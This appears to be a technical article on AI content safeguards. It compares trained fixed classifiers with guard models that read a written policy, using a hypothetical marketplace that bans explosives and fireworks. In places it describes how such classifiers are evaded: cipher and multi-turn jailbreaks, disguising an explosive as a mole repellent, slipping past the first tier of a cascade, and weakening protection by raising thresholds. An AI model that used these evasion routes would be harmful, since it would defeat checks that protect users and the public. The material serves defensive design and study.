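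The delay arises because the language model writes its reasoning one token at a time before giving a verdict. At a hypothetical speed of 100 tokens per second, 250 reasoning tokens take 2.5 seconds. A seller submitting a listing might not mind that wait, but a chatbot user would, unless the operator let the answer begin before the check was finished. Lower reasoning effort shortens the wait, but OpenAI has not published how many tokens each setting typically uses.

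In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning with OpenAI's Safety Reasoner took up to 16% of total compute. If "total" means everything the service ran, it added up to 19% to the rest (0.16/0.84). This figure and the 24% for Anthropic's first trained classifiers measure different things. OpenAI's is a maximum from launches, where it often starts with strict policies and generous compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. It also covers a system in which smaller classifiers pick out the content that needs review, so reasoning about every exchange would have used more compute.

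A guard model can read its policy from the prompt without writing out any reasoning. Shieldstral scores a text in a single pass, so on the marketplace's drafts its costs would be similar to those of Haiku with the policy and no reasoning, rather than those of the reasoning classifiers. According to *Shieldstral*, long reasoning significantly reduces the efficiency of models such as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, but the paper gives no timings.

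However, Shieldstral answers only one question per call. If the marketplace has rules for 30 kinds of product and wants a separate verdict on each, it has to make 30 calls per draft. Caching would save little, because the question comes before the draft in Shieldstral's prompt. Changing the question changes how the model processes everything after it, so the model has to process the draft again each time. A model that accepts several rules at once processes the draft only once for each group of rules.

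The cost of policy-in-prompt classification depends less on the policy than on how much reasoning the model writes. At current Haiku 5.5 prices, checking a million drafts with the policy in the prompt and 250 tokens of reasoning per draft would cost about $145, not much more than the trained classifier cost in early 2025. A trained classifier on the same model would cost about $15.

### Who pays for the training

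With a fixed classifier, much of the expense comes before the first call. OpenAI describes the traditional method as collecting thousands of examples by hand. Synthetic data replaces most of that labour with calls to a language model, but somebody still has to write the constitution, check the generated examples, train the classifiers and choose thresholds. Testing can be the largest expense. Anthropic paid $95,000 in rewards in its first bug bounty, not counting the salaries of the people who ran it.

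Sharma and colleagues point out that data generated from a constitution can also train other safeguards, including probes. Because a linear probe trains quickly, Anthropic's researchers could train several versions at once on the same activations. They found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to save them and move such large amounts of data.

Training a policy-in-prompt guard model can take more work. Shieldstral, for example, used 54.1 million samples. Its developers reduced the number of calls to a language model by reusing each generated text for broader categories, because a text that violates a narrow category also violates the ones above it. They also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and found that it worked about as well as training the whole model.

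But the developer pays this cost once, and every operator can use the result. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard under a permissive licence. The marketplace would have to pay for hardware or hosting, write its policy and label enough listings to test it, but it wouldn't have to train anything. For an operator with few listings or no machine-learning staff, that may be reason enough to choose this design without comparing running costs.

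### When a fixed classifier pays for itself

The choice between the designs comes down to whether cheaper calls make up for more expensive revisions. Over a given period, let n be the number of calls and s the saving per call with the fixed classifier. Let r be the number of times the operator trains it, including the first time, and let F be the cost of each round of retraining and testing. The fixed classifier is cheaper when

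n × s > r × F.

A guard model also needs testing after a policy change, so F should include only the costs beyond those of editing and testing a prompt.

Suppose the marketplace screens 100,000 drafts a day, or 36.5 million a year, and each round of retraining and testing costs $8,000 more than changing the prompt. These numbers are invented, but the savings per call come from the table for short texts, at early-2025 prices.

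| Alternative to a trained Haiku classifier | Saving per million drafts | Saving per year | Training rounds per year that this pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku with the policy | $40 | $1,460 | 0 |
| Haiku with the policy and reasoning | $1,040 | $37,960 | 4 |
| Sonnet with the policy and reasoning | $4,241 | $154,797 | 19 |

If the marketplace would otherwise need a small reasoning model, the fixed classifier is cheaper when trained every three months ($32,000) but not when trained every month ($96,000). If a small model can apply the policy without reasoning, training a classifier never saves money at this volume. If only a large reasoning model is accurate enough, the marketplace could retrain the classifier every three weeks and still save money.

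Lower prices favour the guard model, because they shrink the saving per call from a trained classifier while the cost of labelling and testing stays much the same. With Haiku 5.5, reasoning costs the marketplace only about $130 more per million drafts than a trained classifier would, or $4,745 a year, which is too little to pay for a single training round. The marketplace would have to screen about 170,000 drafts a day for the saving to cover one round a year. A cheap first stage that removed most calls to the guard model would raise that volume further, but a chatbot company with billions of calls would still recover the cost quickly.

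The rule leaves out any difference in what the two classifiers' mistakes cost, but a small difference in accuracy can outweigh everything in the table. If one design wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of drafts, the marketplace loses another 36,500 listings a year. At $1 each in lost fees and staff time, those errors would cancel nearly all of the $37,960 the marketplace saves by not paying for a small model's reasoning.

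## Changing the policy and repairing weaknesses

An operator may want to change its policy, for example by banning a product it used to allow. It may also discover that attackers have found a way to disguise content the policy already bans, in which case the policy stays the same and the classifier has to get better at enforcing it. Keeping the policy in the prompt makes it much faster to change, but the published evidence on repairing weaknesses favours training.

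### Banning consumer fireworks

Suppose the marketplace bans consumer fireworks. Rule F1 now reads "Sellers may not offer consumer fireworks", and E1 still bans homemade explosives. The twelve sealed fountains should now fail, the workshop charge should still fail, and a used bicycle should still pass.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the marketplace edits the policy text. Reversing F1 is not enough, because other parts of the text depend on it.

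| Part of the policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a consumer firework | A factory-sealed product with its original safety label | Any manufactured firework, sealed or opened, with or without a label |
| Criteria for 1 | Homemade explosives (E1) | Homemade explosives (E1) or consumer fireworks (F1) |
| Criteria for 0 | Consumer fireworks (F1) or unrelated goods | Unrelated goods, including firework-themed lamps and fabrics |
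| Example: "Twelve sealed fountains, original labels" | 0, F1 | 1, F1 |

The definition is the easiest part to overlook. While F1 was a permission, a narrow definition was cautious because it allowed only sealed and labelled products. Under a ban, the same wording leaves a gap, because neither rule would cover loose rockets from an opened box, which are neither factory-sealed nor homemade.

When a policy is supplied at inference time, a revised version applies from the next call. OpenAI's guide says operators can update or test policies "instantly" without retraining. It recommends running a revised policy on sample content before rollout to find overly broad definitions and unclear examples.

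A fixed classifier requires the same decision about the definition, followed by more work:

1. **Edit the constitution.** Manufactured fireworks move from the harmless list to the harmful one. The harmless list loses some of its closest neighbours to explosives, so the marketplace adds others, such as firework-themed lamps and tickets to displays.
2. **Replace the examples.** The generator writes new listings for the changed categories. The marketplace relabels or deletes the old firework examples, including their translations and paraphrases, and checks the listings its staff wrote for the general harmless pool.
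3. **Retrain the classifier.** Until the new version is ready, the old one continues to let fireworks through.
4. **Reset the threshold.** The new weights produce different scores, so 0.5 may no longer give the same balance of errors.
5. **Run regression tests.** These check that the change has not broken anything that worked before.

Outdated labels can undo the change when the marketplace resets the threshold. Suppose it uses 1,000 drafts labeled harmless to do this, 30 of them are for legal fireworks, and nobody relabels those 30 after the ban. A new classifier that correctly blocks all 30 will appear to have a false-positive rate of at least 3%. If the limit is 1.5%, the marketplace will raise the threshold until at least 15 of the 30 get through again, probably along with some disguised explosives.

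### Both designs need the same tests

With the guard model, the marketplace doesn't have to collect new training data or retrain, and it usually doesn't have to set a new threshold, but it still has to run the regression tests. If the tests take three days and the other steps take two, the change takes about three days instead of five.

The test set should include listings whose labels must change, listings whose labels must stay the same, and known attacks. Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests because a new classifier can look better overall but be particularly vulnerable to one type of jailbreak.

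A small test set can miss errors that matter at scale. If a new version wrongly changed 1% of the verdicts that should stay the same, a test on 300 such listings would find no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 100,000 drafts a day, that 1% would mean about 1,000 wrong verdicts daily. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the marketplace would need to test about 3,000 listings and find no errors.

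It could also run the old and new versions on a day's drafts and have staff read only the drafts where the verdicts differ. This requires no labels in advance. With a guard model, the comparison can start as soon as someone edits the policy.

OpenAI's guide also suggests A/B testing, in which two versions of a definition run in production at the same time. For a firework ban, this could block some sellers but not others for the same product, so testing on past drafts would be fairer.

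### Published turnaround times

OpenAI says that Safety Reasoner lets it update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. Sharma and colleagues say that a team can adapt a constitution to a new threat and generate the training data without collecting it by hand. They report that they quickly adapted their own classifiers this way when they noticed weaknesses during development.

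Both claims can be true, because OpenAI compares editing a prompt with retraining, while Sharma and colleagues compare generating data with collecting it manually. Neither group reports times in hours or days. Sharma and colleagues added wrongly refused topics to the harmless list and retrained, but they don't report how much this reduced false positives.

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) gives the closest thing to a published figure, reporting that the model cut the cycle of developing and customising a policy "from months to hours". In the procedure it describes, experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples from the written policy without seeing the experts' answers. The experts study the disagreements, clarify the policy and repeat the process until they are satisfied.

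OpenAI gives no measurements to support the claim, and much of the time saved would come from having a model do labelling that people used to do. A team with a fixed classifier could use the same procedure to clarify its constitution before generating any data. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much time an operator saves by keeping the policy in the prompt.

### Repairing a weakness after an attack

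Suppose sellers discover that the marketplace's classifier allows a workshop-made explosive charge if the listing calls it a mole repellent for gardens. E1 already bans the product, so the policy doesn't need to change. With a guard model, the marketplace can add to the prompt either a warning that a harmless product name does not exempt an explosive or one of the disguised listings as an example. With a fixed classifier, the marketplace has to generate similar listings and retrain.

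*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of repair on the same classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, which screened requests to three language models. The study used six jailbreak strategies, such as writing a request in cipher or building up to it over several turns. In the hardest setting, each defence had only one successful example of each strategy to learn from. Another language model then generated up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy.

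The researchers tested the repaired systems on new attacks that used the same strategies, and on altered versions that, for example, used Morse code instead of a simpler cipher.

| Repair | Same strategies | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the classifier on the attacks | Attack success rate falls more than 240-fold | Falls more than 15-fold |
| Put the five most similar attacks in the classifier's prompt | Smaller reduction than fine-tuning | Smaller reduction than fine-tuning |
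| Block text patterns found in the attacks | Falls more than 15-fold | Much less effective than on the same strategies |

Fine-tuning also had little effect on refusals of harmless requests. The comparison somewhat favoured fine-tuning, though, because the fine-tuned classifier was trained on thousands of attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts, while the prompted one was given five attacks at a time and no harmless examples. Peng and colleagues also reset the fine-tuned classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same. They acknowledge that the low refusal rate may be partly because the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat.

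The experiment also predates gpt-oss-safeguard, which might make better use of a written warning. But Anthropic's later comparison of trained and prompted classifiers supports the same conclusion.

When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned only on repeated copies of the original examples, an average of 12% of attacks still succeeded across both test sets. With the generated attacks, the average fell to about 1.3%.

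But some of the generated attacks were not harmful. In one case, the model was supposed to request bomb-making instructions but requested a device to warn a community in an emergency. If such a text enters the training data as an attack, the classifier learns to block a harmless request. Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

The retraining itself was small. Peng and colleagues made one pass over 10,000 to 12,000 examples and trained only a small set of added weights. Even if every example had filled the classifier's 8,192-token limit, the computation would have been at most about

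12,000 × 8,192 × 8 billion × 6 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations,

using the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in a little over three hours. For a classifier of this size, noticing the attack, checking the data and testing the result may therefore take longer than training.

Neither repair can fix a weakness that arises because the classifier doesn't receive the information it needs. The disguised answers that led Anthropic to build its exchange classifier are one example. Similarly, if a seller shows the explosive only in a photograph, no warning or training example will help a classifier that reads only text.

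Rapid repair also depends on someone noticing the attack before it does much harm. Peng and colleagues point out that it works better when each failure has limited consequences or when an attacker needs many exchanges to succeed. The marketplace can remove a listing that should not have appeared, but a chatbot company cannot take back weapons instructions that a user has already read. Attackers who know how the operator makes repairs may also be able to design new attacks with that method in mind.

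A repair can also accidentally shift the line between allowed and prohibited products. Given a warning about mole repellents, a guard model might start to block ordinary mole traps. The marketplace should test a repair on similar harmless products as well as on the attack.

### When new wording changes the verdict

An operator may reword a policy to make it clearer, without meaning to change any verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether verdicts stay the same after such rewording. They had general-purpose language models judge records of AI agents' actions under a written safety policy, then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. Three people checked that each rewrite kept features such as the rules' strength, scope and exceptions.

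Since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, Weng and colleagues measured

excess changes = changes after the rewrite − changes when the same prompt is run again,

with both expressed as shares of all verdicts. The excess reached 9.1 percentage points in the worst case. For three of the four small models, the most disruptive rewrite moved exceptions out of the rules they belonged to and into a separate section at the front. An operator might easily make that change just to tidy up a policy.

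When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". The smallest effect of a real change was more than three times the largest excess from rewording, so their figures don't support their conclusion that the models react with comparable strength to both.

The 9.1 points may also overstate the problem in ordinary use. In one of the two datasets, the researchers chose ambiguous cases for half of their sample, but these make up only about a tenth of the full dataset. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess changes after equivalent rewrites. Even so, 18% to 43% of the changes in the main tests were on clear cases, where rewording should have made no difference.

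An overall accuracy score can hide these changes. In *LPG*'s rule-shuffling experiment, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B with reasoning barely changed, but it gave the same verdict in every order on only 89% of cases. New errors must have roughly cancelled out corrections. DynaGuard was consistent on 87% of cases. The marketplace should therefore compare the old and new verdicts for each listing.

Even a change to the output format can alter a classifier's error rates. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut Gemma-2-9B's false-alarm rate on an ethics benchmark from 26% to 4%, but raised the share of violations it missed from 6% to 46%. Rewording the instructions barely affected the same model on that benchmark, but cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on another from 97% to 49%. Both are small, older general-purpose models, and a guard model trained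 on many policies and formats may be less sensitive to such changes.

Adding a rule can also affect how well a guard model applies the existing rules, because the model reads them together. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of written policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's average score rose from 23.6% to 52.4% when it checked one rule per call instead of the whole policy. Separate calls would also keep an edit to F1 from changing the model's verdicts under E1, but they cost more, and the marketplace's software would have to combine the results and apply any exceptions that involve several rules.

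### Keeping track of versions

A guard model can serve many customers with different policies. If the marketplace adds a warning about mole repellents to its prompt, only the marketplace benefits, while retraining the model can protect every customer who uses the new weights. Retraining can also change verdicts for those customers, even if none of them has edited a policy. To explain a past decision, an operator therefore needs to know which versions of the policy and the model produced it.

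Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" for recording this kind of information. It lists the model version, the audit date, the number of repeated runs, the method for extracting a verdict from the model's output, and the results of the wording tests. OpenAI's guide describes Osprey, an open-source rules engine from the safety-tools organisation ROOST. For each decision, Osprey logs the rule that called gpt-oss-safeguard and the policy category and rationale the model returned. The marketplace should also save the exact policy text, or it can't rerun a disputed decision.

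Saving complete versions also makes it safer to reverse a change. The marketplace's original policy gave E1 precedence over F1 when a seller bundled a workshop charge with legal fountains. After the ban, the precedence rule seems redundant because both products are forbidden, so somebody might delete it. If the marketplace later allows fireworks for New Year and restores only the old wording of F1, the bundle might pass. Restoring the complete earlier version would bring back the precedence rule.

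### Who may change the policy

Retraining a classifier usually involves several people and a test before release, so someone may catch a careless change. But anyone with access to a prompt can edit it in a minute. Suppose a support worker is tired of complaints about blocked craft products and adds "kits of any kind" to the criteria for 0. Sellers can then get explosives through by calling them kits. The complaints stop, and nobody outside the marketplace has a reason to report the mistake.

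Fixed classifiers have a similar weakness, because someone can change the threshold without retraining the model. In the earlier marketplace example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 tripled the attack success rate. Controls on who may edit the policy should therefore also cover thresholds, examples, output formats and the software that acts on the verdicts.

The marketplace's policy staff could decide what to ban, and its engineers could add examples of new disguises. A second person would approve each change after the regression tests. In an emergency, one person could tighten the rules immediately but not loosen them. A hasty restriction can block many honest sellers, so it should expire after a day or two unless somebody has tested and approved it.

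## Systems that use both

A fixed classifier takes little compute to run, and a guard model that takes its policy from the prompt makes that policy easy to edit, so an operator may want to use both. The operator can run a fixed classifier in front of a guard model, train a fixed classifier on a guard model's labels, or have each classifier enforce different rules.

### A fixed filter in front of a guard model

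OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner, its internal policy-reading model, on only some content. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that, for biology and self-harm, it first uses small classifiers to select content on the subject. These classifiers miss little of the relevant content but also select many harmless texts. Safety Reasoner then judges what they select.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer version for biological, chemical and cyber risks. It has two tiers:

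1. Topical classifiers scan the messages in every conversation. Some read the model's activations, and the others are an updated version of those OpenAI used with GPT-5.5 and earlier models.
2. If any of them flags the content as belonging to a covered subject, a safety reasoner "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard" decides where the answer falls in a taxonomy of threats. It blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

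The filter only has to recognise a subject, which helps when the policy changes. Suppose the marketplace's filter picks out anything to do with fireworks or explosives. If the marketplace then bans consumer fireworks, it only has to edit the guard model's prompt, because listings for sealed fountains already reach that model. A filter trained to pick out violations of E1 would have learned to ignore sealed fountains, so the guard model would never receive them and the new rule would have no effect. Even a topical filter has this problem when the subject is new. A ban on used bicycles would have no effect until the marketplace retrained the filter or sent bicycle listings straight to the guard model.

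The filter also limits how many violations the whole system can catch. If r₁ is the share of violations that the filter passes on, and r₂ is the share of those that the guard model catches, the overall recall is

R = r₁ × r₂,

which can't exceed r₁. Suppose the marketplace gets 100,000 drafts a day, of which 200 violate E1, and the guard model wrongly flags 1% of the harmless drafts it reads. All the counts are invented.

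| System | Drafts the guard model reads | Violations among them | Violations blocked | Overall recall | Harmless drafts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter, guard model catches 95% | 5,000 | 180 | 171 | 85.5% | 48 |
| Narrow filter, guard model catches 100% | 5,000 | 180 | 180 | 90% | 48 |
| Wide filter, guard model catches 95% | 20,000 | 198 | 188 | 94% | 198 |
| No filter, guard model catches 95% | 100,000 | 200 | 190 | 95% | 998 |

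The guard model never receives the 20 violations that the narrow filter misses, so a clearer policy or more reasoning can't recover them. Widening the filter recovers 18 of them but gives the guard model four times as much to process. The filter also reduces false positives, because the marketplace blocks a harmless draft only if both classifiers flag it. The real reduction would be smaller than the table shows, because the harmless drafts that a filter selects resemble drafts about explosives more than the average draft does, and the guard model would misclassify more than 1% of them.

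OpenAI escalates content that any of its topical classifiers flags, which should raise r₁. If two classifiers each miss 10% of violations, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent and 10% when they miss the same violations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe and a text classifier shared fewer mistakes than two text classifiers did, so combining the two kinds probably helps.

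An attacker needs to get past only one of the tiers. If the filter classifies a homemade explosive charge as an ordinary garden product because the seller calls it a mole repellent, the listing never reaches the guard model, so a warning about mole repellents in that model's prompt is useless.

Such misses are also hard to notice. If the marketplace's staff review only the drafts that reach the guard model, they will never see the 20 violations. One remedy is to run the guard model overnight on a random tenth of the drafts that the narrow filter did not pass on. With the numbers above, the guard model would check 9,500 drafts a day, correctly flag about two violations, and raise roughly 95 false alarms.

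Test sets can have the same blind spot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one test of Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards that used traffic about finding software vulnerabilities, sampled from Anthropic's monitoring probes and graded by a language model. This sample leaves out whatever the probes missed. OpenAI tests both tiers together on cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples. The investigators' conversations and the synthetic examples can include violations that the filter would have missed.

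Reasoning on only part of the traffic also limits the delay. In higher-risk uses of Astra, activation classifiers monitor the answer as the model writes it. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then resumes or blocks it. If a check took 2.5 seconds and 5% of answers triggered one, the average delay across all answers would be 0.125 seconds, although the affected users would wait 2.5 seconds.

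### Training a fixed classifier on a guard model's labels

A new policy usually needs many corrections in its first weeks and few after that. The marketplace could use a guard model while the policy is changing and replace it with a small fixed classifier later:

1. The guard model checks drafts under the current policy, and staff reword the policy when they disagree with a verdict.
2. Once the wording has settled, the guard model labels a large set of stored drafts.
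3. The marketplace trains the small classifier on these labels and tests it on drafts that people have labelled.
4. The small classifier takes over the daily traffic.

At the Haiku 5.5 prices used earlier, a reasoning guard model could label 50,000 drafts for about $7. Most of the cost of a training round would still come from people checking the labels and testing the result.

This arrangement also makes policy changes easier. After the ban on consumer fireworks, the guard model can relabel all the stored drafts under the new policy, so no outdated labels remain in the training data. It can also screen firework listings until the new classifier is ready.

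The main danger is that the small classifier learns the guard model's mistakes. Suppose that a share η of a certain kind of listing really violates the policy, and that the guard model gives listings of this kind the wrong label with probability ε. The share that it labels as violations is

η′ = (1 − ε) × η + ε × (1 − η).

With enough data, a good classifier learns to give these listings a score of about η′. For sealed fountains under the original policy, η is 0. If the guard model mislabels 10% of them at random, the classifier scores them at 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 still gives the right verdict for all of them. The small classifier is then more accurate than the model that labelled its data. But if the guard model applies "homemade" to every small licensed fireworks maker, ε is close to 1 for their listings, and so is the score. At the same threshold, the classifier learns the guard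 model's mistake on a clear-cut kind of listing if the guard model makes that mistake more than half the time.

The overall error rate of the labels doesn't reveal which case applies. Suppose the guard model mislabels 1,000 of 10,000 drafts.

| | Mistakes scattered at random | Mistakes all on licensed makers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ideal classifier's errors on 10,000 similar drafts | Almost none | About 1,000 |
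| Its agreement with the guard model | About 90% | Almost 100% |

A classifier that has inherited the guard model's mistakes will agree with the guard model more often than one that hasn't. The marketplace therefore has to test its classifier against human labels, with enough examples of each kind of listing to reveal consistent errors.

Mazza and Levi's small classifiers did much worse when trained on unchecked labels than on checked ones, which suggests that labelling errors carry over to the classifier. But the check also changed which examples remained, so the result doesn't measure how much of a labelling model's error carries over.

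Training on ordinary drafts would also leave the small classifier poorly prepared for attacks. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges that it had altered to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about. It then repeatedly added attacks from automated red teaming and gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by AI agents. The marketplace would similarly need to disguise some of its listings before training.

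Anthropic's revision of Fable 5's biology safeguards partly resembles this arrangement. At launch in June 2026, the classifier blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, used the revised version to make new training data, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August update sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic doesn't say whether a policy-reading model labelled the new data.

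The revision took up to two months from launch. If the policy had been kept in a prompt, Anthropic would not have needed to retrain, but it would still have needed the expert review.

### Separate classifiers for separate rules

Some of the marketplace's rules hardly ever change. It will always ban homemade explosives, and one missed listing could get someone killed. Other rules differ between shops, such as whether a shop accepts used goods or how it may describe a discount. The marketplace could train a fixed classifier for explosives and give a guard model the rules of whichever shop the draft belongs to. Both would check every draft, and the marketplace would publish only those that passed both checks.

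A shop's staff could then edit their own rules without weakening E1, and hidden instructions that manipulate the guard model would not affect the explosives classifier. The marketplace could also spend most of its red-teaming budget on explosives, where a miss does the most harm.

Using both classifiers can increase false positives. If the explosives classifier blocks 0.1% of harmless drafts and the guard model blocks 1%, together they could block up to 1.1%. Unlike in a cascade, neither classifier can correct the other's false positives.

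Both models can also miss a borderline product. The explosives classifier might score the firework kit 0.4 and let it through, while the guard model has no rule on explosives because the marketplace moved E1 out of its prompt. Leaving a short version of E1 in the prompt would give the kit a second check but make the policy slightly longer.

A business that builds on another company's language model may already have a version of this arrangement. OpenAI's examples for gpt-oss-safeguard include a gaming forum that wants to classify posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. A language-model provider's weapons safeguards would not cover either use. If the forum also uses a hosted model, the provider's classifiers screen for weapons content and the forum's guard model screens for cheating. But the forum can't inspect the provider's classifiers or change their thresholds.

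Rules can also vary between customers without a guard model. According to the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic applies Fable 5's cyber classifier to that model too, but lets users search for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searching for them in compiled programs, the form in which software runs, because attackers more often have to work without the source. Verified security professionals can apply for exemptions, and business customers can have further blocks removed for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission).

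This works as long as the exceptions follow distinctions that the classifier already makes. If it scores three activities separately, software can ignore any combination of the scores, which allows eight policies from one set of weights. Anthropic doesn't explain whether its exemptions work this way, use different thresholds or switch to another classifier. A customer who wants a distinction the classifier wasn't trained to make, such as between two brands of firework, still needs a retrained classifier or a guard model.

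### Classifiers deployed in 2026

The developers' descriptions from 2026 fit these arrangements only in part.

| Safeguard | What the developer describes | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: biological, chemical and cyber risks | Topical classifiers, then a safety reasoner | Fixed filter in front of a policy-reading model |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5: cyber | A probe, then a trained language-model classifier | Same data flow, but apparently fixed at both stages |
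| Claude Fable 5: biology | Classifier retrained on data made from a constitution | Fixed; source of the labels not stated |
| Claude Opus 5: chemical weapons | Classifiers that block the most serious content | Fixed or policy-reading not stated |

Astra's place in the table depends on OpenAI's comparison of the second tier to gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI also calls the second-tier model "specially trained", so it may have learned much of the taxonomy in training, as Roblox Guard learned Roblox's policy. In its description of the design, OpenAI does not include the taxonomy's text, say whether that text appears in the prompt, or give the share of traffic that reaches the safety reasoner. OpenAI says the description is a public summary of an internal report that contains details attackers could use.

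Outside tests of Astra cover the whole system, including the model's own refusals. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with software exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Unlike ordinary attackers, its red teamers could read the model's reasoning and the internal policies.

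In describing the cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, Anthropic doesn't say who or what labelled the training exchanges, or what instructions the second classifier receives. It modelled the system on Constitutional Classifiers, which suggests that the policy is in the weights. In the Fable 5.1 tests, Anthropic used an "LLM policy grader" to decide whether coding sessions were purely defensive, so that it could measure how often the classifiers blocked legitimate work. It doesn't mention training on the grader's labels.

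Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an example of repairing a fixed system. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded on June 12 with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The bypass had exposed only low-risk work inside the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Anthropic widened this margin in the classifiers that make the final decision, so the additional false flags affect users. Widening only the filter of a cascade would mainly have added computation.

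Anthropic uses the same chemical and biological protections for its newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as for Opus 5. Google DeepMind describes its mitigation plans in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation as the areas of severe risk. This list does not show which kind of classifier protects Gemini, so Google has no row in the table.
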